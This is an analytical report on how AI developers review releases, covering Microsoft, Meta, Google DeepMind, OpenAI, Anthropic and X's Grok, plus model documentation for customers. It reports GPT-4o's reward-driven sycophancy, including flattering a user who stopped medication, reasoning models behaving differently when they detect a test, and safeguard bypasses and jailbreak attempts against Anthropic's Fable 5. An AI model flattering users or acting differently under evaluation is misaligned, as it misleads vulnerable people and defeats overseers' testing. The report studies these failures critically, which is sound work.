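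Microsoft describes these figures inconsistently. It says twice that agents accounted for 30% of Sensitive Use cases, or about 135, but a summary applies the same percentage to all of the nearly 2,500 reviews, which would be about 750. The company also describes the 2,500 as reviews it conducted, releases it assessed and cases that teams submitted for guidance. These aren't equivalent, since a team can ask for guidance on a product and never release it. It is also unclear whether the 2,500 include the 450 Sensitive Use cases. If they do, about 18% of all cases got the closer review.

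Product teams run their own basic tests, and central teams do more testing on high-impact systems. The central teams run shared benchmarks on subjects such as biology research, hazardous content and AI companionship, and have a tool that turns a written definition of a risk into test questions and scores the answers, with specialists involved. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the newest and riskiest systems, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times its previous level. Even if each operation covered a different release, the total would equal only about 4% of the 2,500 reviews, though the comparison is rough because the two periods overlap by only six months. Concentrating effort this way works only if the sorting process sends the right systems to the red team.

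Microsoft's researchers have also found faults in the methods that companies use to test models. Common ways of scoring red-team attacks and of using one language model to grade another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. In other work, reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected a test and complied with harmful requests more often when the requests seemed hypothetical. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Reporting these problems makes Microsoft's account of its methods more credible, but it does not show how well the company tested any particular product.

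### From the risk list to the release

Microsoft's case study of two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, describes a review from beginning to end. The development team listed explicit violence, nudity and risks to children as the main dangers. It first filtered the training data to remove harmful material, including images of child sexual abuse, so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce it.

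The team then tested MAI-Image-1 without any outside safeguards. Like nearly all image generators without them, it produced some harmful pictures when testers wrote prompts designed to trick it, such as prompts with coded messages. The team switched on filters that screened both the prompts and the finished pictures, and tried a collection of attacks. A few pictures still needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors. In a later test on a public benchmark, the improved filters blocked more images.

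The last check was for child safety. Testers noticed that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team judged a missed case to be much worse than a false alarm, so it made the filters more sensitive, knowing that they would also block some harmless pictures. The hospital faced the same trade-off when it chose an alarm threshold. MAI-Image-1 came out in autumn 2025.

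MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, started with the same safeguards. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 of its pictures and found a "very small number" that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. They rated the risk as low. Microsoft does not give the number, but if it was five, the rate would be about 0.25%, or 25,000 in every 10 million pictures. Even if reviewers had found none in 2,000 pictures, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.15%, or 15,000 in 10 million, assuming the test prompts resembled those of real users. The examples suggest that most of the flagged pictures would be harmless, but readers cannot check this.

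Microsoft tested MAI-Image-2 centrally and tightened the filters for pictures involving children before offering the model to developers on Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Teams added further safeguards when they built the models into Bing Image Creator, a consumer product. Assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint, but Microsoft does not say whether they ever sent a model back.

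Microsoft says less about the tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings from a user's work account. Cowork needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on its own. The reviewers, working with the red team, listed four main risks: prompts that get round its safeguards, hidden instructions in material it reads, harmful content, and mistakes. The product team then ran custom tests, which showed "a higher degree of resistance". Microsoft gives no numbers and does not say what it was comparing Cowork with. It describes the safeguards in more detail. Cowork has to ask before sending or changing anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission, and it can access only data that the user can access. Some customers got Cowork in late March 2026, and general release followed in June.

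For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the reviewers worried that users would leave out important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight. To address this, the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Knowing how often the finished product asks for relevant details that users leave out would be even more useful.

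Microsoft does not report how many releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It describes rules that could stop a release. Uses in a "restricted" category cannot go ahead, and the teams behind an agent that answers customers' questions halt deployment if it fails their quality tests. Microsoft does not say how often either rule has stopped a release. The case studies describe changes, but mostly do not distinguish those a reviewer insisted on from those the product team would have made anyway. Every product in the case studies reached users, so they cannot show what happens when a review goes badly.

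Microsoft also buys AI from other companies, and the new Standard is the first to include a chapter on deploying their applications. Employees have to check the supplier's documents for intended uses and limits, assess the risks of their own use, and record the residual risk and why they are going ahead. The hospital would need to do much the same with the urgency model. All four examples in this part of the report are of Microsoft's own products, so none shows how the company handles a supplier that won't answer its questions, which is probably the hardest part of being a customer. Microsoft also publishes documents for its own customers and takes reports of problems after release.

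### Letting software do the first review

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses AI for more of the review itself. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team has to do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, including ones that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback.

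Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents showed, however, that it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts may be true, because a change in a sensitive area can be trivial, such as moving a button on a page of parental controls. But somebody has to recognise that the change is trivial, and under the new process that judgement seems to depend largely on the product team's answers.

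Critics objected to giving product teams this much responsibility. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not mainly judged on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the US privacy group EPIC, adds that risk assessment requires expertise in several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for moving quickly, but she wanted people to check it.

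Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports that Meta passes issues flagged by the automated review to people, including issues in areas the automation does not cover. This helps with the risks the software detects. But if a product team leaves an important fact out of the questionnaire, the software may flag nothing, and a person would learn of the project only through an audit or a complaint.

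In March 2026, Meta published *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), in which its chief compliance and privacy officer for product describes a programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. The software fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and looks for problems in proposals and code while engineers are still writing them. Problems are usually cheaper to fix before launch. In most cases, according to Protti, AI does a "first pass" and experts double-check it.

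That sounds like more human involvement than NPR described. Meta may have changed the process in the ten months between the two accounts, or "double-checking" may mean looking at a sample. Protti does not say what share of reviews the company has automated. The post claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures to support this, such as how often the experts disagree with the software.

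Checking only a sample of automated decisions could leave many mistakes unfound. Suppose Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and makes 18,000 of the decisions automatically. If auditors check 300 of the automated decisions at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are wrong, which could still mean about 180 bad decisions. Spending ten minutes on each of the 18,000 would take experts 3,000 hours a year, the work of about two full-time employees. This would cost a company of Meta's size very little, but ten minutes is too short to discover much that the questionnaire left out.

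According to the internal documents, Meta's Irish headquarters was also to keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. If people there still review features that software has approved elsewhere, Meta could compare the two kinds of review by counting the problems that people find and the software misses. Neither NPR nor Protti mentions such a count.

### Who approves a frontier model

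Google reviews models and the applications built on them separately. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Expert risk reviews and several other forums handle applications.

For the most serious risks, the laboratory follows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. The framework covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and dangers from AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control. For most of these dangers, Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level, which is roughly the minimum capability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for some risks, which are lower levels at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

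Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff normally test how close it is to each level. They set an alert threshold below the critical level, to allow for progress before the next full assessment. If the model has reached none of the levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable. Otherwise, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

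The release can then go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. Google DeepMind does not name this body in the framework. It is most likely the Launch Review forum, but the published documents do not link the two. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new capability levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, because an outsider cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

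Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company considerable discretion. A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. When judging the risk of misuse, the company may also consider what others have already released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, one more release may add little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

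Google DeepMind also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which compares the model with these levels. Google says the report explains why the company decided that the model was safe to release. Outside experts can dispute the reasons for a particular decision, but an annual total gives them no reasons to dispute.

Anthropic ran one of its checks earlier, a 24-hour review before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview widely. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For dangers connected with AI research and loss of control, it also covers "high-risk" internal use. In principle, then, before its misuse safeguards were finished, Google staff might be using a model that could help attackers. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls on employees, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient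 for that period.

Such written policies are now common among the leading developers, and METR counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It notes that the companies behind three of the policies intended to explore oversight by their boards or by third parties. An intention to explore oversight does not give an outsider the power to stop a release.

### Testers from outside

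Some companies let outsiders test their models. Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute. These let evaluators with national security expertise examine its models and systems, try to get round the safeguards, and suggest improvements. Microsoft also worked with ten firms on general testing, and with eight firms and government institutes on high-severity risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft does not say how long these testers had, what they found, or whether any of them could delay a release. Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. The American government finalised its own testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell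 what the companies' participation involves.

More outside checking may follow. On 3 December 2026, officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each promised to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to engage an outside auditor by 31 December. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Microsoft is not one of the six. An auditor might see records that the public never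 will, but an auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason not to upset it. How useful the audits are will depend largely on whether the auditors can publish their findings and what happens if they object to a release.

### What the counts cannot show

Suppose a company reports 2,500 reviews in a year and no refusals. Its product teams may know the rules well enough to fix every serious problem before the review, or its reviewers may approve whatever they receive. Refusal counts are useful but don't establish how strict the reviews are, since a company with many refusals could have strict reviewers or careless engineers.

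Growth in activity is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's red team did 1.5 times as much testing as before, but if the number of risky products doubled, the average product got less testing. The increase in Sensitive Use cases could mean that Microsoft is building more dangerous products, that its teams are reporting them more honestly, or that agents meet the criteria more often.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, while Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, but an exercise may take much more or less time than an operation. Meta's tens of thousands of reviews include privacy and legal compliance matters unrelated to machine learning, so the total does not show that Meta examines its models more thoroughly than Microsoft does.

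A company could report more informative figures, such as how many releases its reviewers changed, delayed or refused at each level of risk, and how many serious problems appeared after release that the review should have caught. It could also have independent reviewers repeat a random sample of its assessments without seeing the original decisions. If they disagreed with those decisions in 30 of 200 cases, readers would learn more about the quality of the reviews than from a total of 2,500. A high number would embarrass the company and might matter in court, which may be one reason companies prefer to publish counts of activity.

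Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a post that accompanied the company's report, argues that nobody can meaningfully assess progress if every organisation measures AI risks differently. Microsoft is helping MLCommons, an engineering consortium, to develop shared benchmarks. These could make the test results of different models comparable, but a developer would still have to disclose what it did when a model scored badly.

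## Releases that show how review decisions are made

Three releases from 2025 and 2026 show more than annual totals do about what happens when a tester has doubts and a launch is near. OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT despite some testers' unease and withdrew it within days. Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public, although its own safety policy did not require this. The social network X gave its users an image editor that some used to make sexualised pictures of women and children, and the European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks before releasing it.

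### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week.

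OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause of the model's sycophancy. Late in training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

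Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared the results. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The fixed questions and the A/B test gave good results. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were concerned more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

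None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Georgetown Law points out that public sets of test questions for sycophancy also existed.

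OpenAI had favourable quantitative results, but some of its testers had vague concerns. It relied on the results and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI does not say who approved the launch, which is one of the questions Georgetown Law wants answered.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on such a test, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the model. The only warning came from the hands-on testers, who judged the model in a different way.

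Hindsight makes it easy to judge the decision too harshly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' feeling that something was off was a poor reason to stop this update if they had felt that way about most of them, but a very good reason if they had never said so before. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have such doubts. It also describes the choice as either launching or withholding the update, though it could perhaps have spent a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed.

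Monitoring worked better than the review. By Sunday, staff could see from users' reactions that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been in use for several days, and some people had received bad advice from it.

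Georgetown Law connects the failure with a broader decline in safety work at OpenAI. The company had dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024 and had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. These changes may have contributed, but by OpenAI's own account, the people making the decision received the warning and did not change their minds. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate.

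OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The fuller account of 2 May admitted them and promised changes. The most important was that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to:

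- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its test questions and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update before its launch;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to announce updates, but only the company knows whether a tester's doubts have since stopped an update. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the company had made the changes. Even a published sycophancy score would show only that a test existed, since OpenAI might still launch a model that did badly on it.

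### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic acted on alarming results from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem, so a clean test result can be weak evidence that software has no flaws.

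On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that would give the model to a limited group of organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic in launching it, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic gave two main reasons for limiting access. Attackers could use the same abilities as defenders, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses. It also expected other developers to have similar models before long, so defenders needed a head start.

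Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from the requirements of its formal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and the company's assessment under it concluded that those risks remained low. A company that did only what the policy required could apparently have put the model on sale. The restriction depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers at the time.

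The published account does not name those managers or mention anyone who disagreed with them. It gives more detail about the tests. Outside groups, including government organisations, examined the model for several serious risks. The model did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that they were no longer much use, and Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. The company also admits that, late in the process, it discovered mistakes that could have made it underestimate what the model could do.

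Some critics objected to the timing of Anthropic's risk discussion for Mythos. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it came too late. The policy requires Anthropic to publish such a discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on whether the partners' access counts as a public deployment. If it does not, a company could give a model to dozens of large organisations before it had to tell the public anything about the risks.

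*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, grants that Anthropic's caution may be justified but sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. It compares the announcement with OpenAI's in 2019, which attracted a lot of attention when the company withheld its model GPT-2 because of the danger of disinformation. The article argues that Anthropic had little to lose by creating excitement before selling Mythos Preview, as long as the model was ahead of its rivals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, however, the software developer Willison found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

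Both views may be right, since a company can benefit from a precaution that is also necessary. Maintainers have repaired the flaws in OpenBSD and the video software, which shows that the danger was real. The article also reports that 99% of the flaws the model had found still needed fixing at the time of the announcement. That is a good reason for some delay, but it does not show how long the delay needed to be.

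The delay was short. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the difficulty was now repairing them quickly enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone.

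This model, Claude Fable 5, came with separate programs called classifiers, which detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said these safeguards were now robust enough. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to replace Mythos Preview, which the company had never planned to release generally. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic's announcement on 2 June suggested a longer wait, but the classifiers were probably close to finished by then, because the company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch.

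Before the launch, outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic disclosed this and launched anyway, arguing that nobody can prevent such techniques completely and that the aim is to make them slow and expensive to find.

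On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government overruled the release by prohibiting Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way past some of the safeguards. The company replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. It also argued, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

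This dispute is hard to judge from outside because nearly all the published detail comes from Anthropic, which says the government did not explain its concern in its letter. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that they can test both before a broad release. However, the dispute arose even though officials had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards.

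The two-level arrangement has continued. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. In October, it opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic thus offers different customers different releases of much the same model, which is less drastic than selling it to everyone or to nobody.

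### Grok's image editor

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their decisions. Much less is known about any review of the image editor in Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company and available inside X. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, critics and lawsuits.

According to a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). People soon found they could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and some did this with photographs of children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users made and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure comes from a campaign group, not a court or regulator.

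X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* reports that X then announced in January, under pressure from European regulators, that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. A Commission official said these measures did not remove the broader concerns.

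The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks that their services create, including the spread of illegal content. It also imposes a duty similar to a release review. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to assess any Grok feature with a critical impact on the platform's risks and send the Commission a report before deploying it. This duty falls on the platform regardless of who built the model, and it does not require X to wait for permission.

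X's annual risk assessments do not suggest that it took this duty seriously. Vergnolle, a researcher, found that none of the three it has published mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered the controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This is a legal form of the inventory problem, because a platform that decides for itself which products to assess can leave out the most dangerous one. The annual assessments do not settle the Commission's question, though, since X could have sent a separate report about Grok.

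The evidence about tests and safeguards is also incomplete. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Virginia's attorney general accuses Musk's companies of removing standard safeguards and advertising a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. The companies have not had to answer these accusations at trial. Their AI subsidiary told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. But users needed only a photograph and a few words to do so. Microsoft had checked its own image generator for nudity and risks to children before releasing it that autumn, so this kind of misuse was not hard to foresee.

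Regulators elsewhere have moved faster than the Commission. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Grok images had broken the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The next day, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an investigation that had found such images still on Grok's platform. Virginia and Oregon sued in November. None of this establishes whether X assessed the risks before the launch, which the European inquiry has to decide.

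By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, the inquiry had no outcome. If the Commission thinks that X broke the law, it will first publish preliminary findings. X can then read the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. These cases can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and did not issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that speed, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028.

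The EU has banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, and the ban took effect in the same week as the findings against Meta. Vergnolle doubts that a new law is the best answer when the Commission has not finished enforcing the existing one. One advantage of a ban is that a regulator can look at what a tool produces without having to reconstruct what a company knew before the launch.

### Reviews that nobody hears about

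These cases became famous because something went wrong or, with Mythos Preview, because the developer announced its caution, so they don't show how often reviews work without attracting attention. Suppose one company's new products contain 100 serious faults in a year and its reviewers catch 95, while another company's products contain ten and its reviewers catch five. Each company then has five public failures. Judged by those failures alone, the two reviews would look equally good, although one catches 95% of serious faults and the other only half. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many faults the reviewers caught. The public knows what Microsoft's testers caught in its image generators only because Microsoft chose to write about it.

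Many failures also go unnoticed. If the hospital's urgency model gave slightly low scores to stroke patients who complained of dizziness, some would wait too long for a doctor, and their families would probably never learn that a model was involved. The ChatGPT and Grok failures were easier to notice because millions of people could see that ChatGPT's replies had become flattering, and users posted Grok's pictures on a public website.

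## What customers are told about a model

If a supplier knows that its model underrates stroke patients who complain of dizziness, it can warn the hospitals that buy the model. Nurses could then watch for such patients and would be more likely to notice the model's mistakes. Hospitals will get the warning only if the supplier chooses to share it or if the law or a contract requires it to.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an emergency call centre in Ohio that bought a system to translate text messages sent to 911. The system, advertised as supporting 55 languages, came from a software company that uses Microsoft's cloud service for the translation. The company had given the centre's staff no test results, and the staff said that Microsoft does not provide access to the model or its training data.

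Court and Downing visited the centre in September 2025 with colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali. They learned that the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers almost always text in Latin letters. The supplier could have explained both limits in two sentences.

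### What a customer needs, and where to find it

How serious a model's fault is depends on how the model is used. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally writes a false summary, which matters much less for a film review than for a legal contract. Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM, say that buyers often receive no details of how a model was built or checked for risk, and have to rely on the developer's documents and public benchmarks.

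To work out what would happen on its own wards, a hospital needs to know how often a model misses urgent patients, how often it wrongly flags others, and how many patients each rate is based on. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because two models with the same accuracy can have very different error rates. In the supplier's tests of the urgency model, one patient in five was urgent. With that mix, a model that flags 90% of the urgent patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others is right 90% of the time. A model that flags only half of the urgent patients and never raises a false alarm is also right 90% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9), but it misses five times as many urgent patients.

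Customers can look for this information in four kinds of document. A model card states a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A platform or application card does the same for a service that customers build on or a finished product. A procurement questionnaire lists a buyer's questions for possible suppliers, and a contract sets out what each side owes the other. The table gives a rough idea of what each kind can provide, though individual documents vary a lot.

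| What the customer needs | Model card | Platform or application card | Procurement questionnaire | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Usually, in general terms | Usually, for the whole product | Can ask about the customer's own use | Can make the limits binding |
| Error rates for each type of case | Often only averages | Sometimes, for the whole product | Can ask about particular groups | Can require results and set minimum standards |
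| Known faults | Often a general warning | Often a warning with some advice | Can ask about specific faults and past incidents | Can require disclosure, including of faults found later |
| Origin of the training data | Often brief | Rarely | Can ask whether the customer's records were included | Can include a guarantee |
| Safeguards and residual risk | Rarely, since many safeguards are outside the model | Usually the safeguards, less often what gets past them | Can ask for test results with the safeguards on | Can forbid the supplier to weaken them |
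| Changes to the model | Covers one version | Covers the current product | Can ask how the supplier handles updates | Can require notice and time to test again |
| Access for testing | No | No | Can ask for a trial | Can grant it |

Model cards are free and available before the customer has chosen a supplier, but the developer writes them for a general audience and decides what to include. A customer can use a questionnaire to ask specifically about dizzy stroke patients, although the supplier can answer vaguely or not at all. A customer with enough bargaining power to get the terms it wants can achieve the most through a contract. The contract can also make the supplier's answers to the questionnaire binding, which gives the supplier a reason to answer carefully.

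### What model cards contain

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and most popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now have one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card of some kind. About 75% had fields specifically for safety, and 85% had an explicit licence. Only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

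Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words related to safety. They found words about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and about bias for 183. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of such words. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of these words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

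Counting words is a crude measure of how well a card informs its readers. A card gets credit for warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which Chae and colleagues criticise as too vague to use. It might get none for a careful test described in other words. All 500 models were very popular, so the study cannot show whether they have better cards than obscure models. Still, if customers' choices were pushing developers to write fuller cards, the study would probably have found some connection between fuller cards and downloads.

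Developers often train one model partly on the outputs of another, and the cards also give little information about this. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose it in a standard way. A hospital that bought two models so that it could check one against the other might not know that both were trained partly on the same third model's outputs and shared its faults.

In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with models from the site about model documentation. Only 22% of the publishers said that they provided complete documentation for more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said that time pressure always or often prevented complete documentation, and almost 40% said the same of the technical difficulty of recording everything. Only about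 13% said the same of competition, and about 13% said it of secrecy about their data.

Secrecy may matter more outside Hugging Face, because a company with valuable secrets is less likely to publish its model there. The sample was also small and mostly self-selected, since only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part. The finding is most useful as a warning against assuming that publishers are hiding something whenever a card has a gap, since some had run out of time.

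Publishers and users also disagreed about where information belongs. Ajibode and colleagues asked about 20 types of information and found statistically significant differences for 16. For example, 65% of publishers put test results in the README, the introductory file that accompanies a model, while the most common answer among users was the model card. On Hugging Face the README is normally the model card, so some of this disagreement may be about terminology. That explanation is less likely for training settings, which publishers mostly put in the README and users most often looked for in a separate configuration file.

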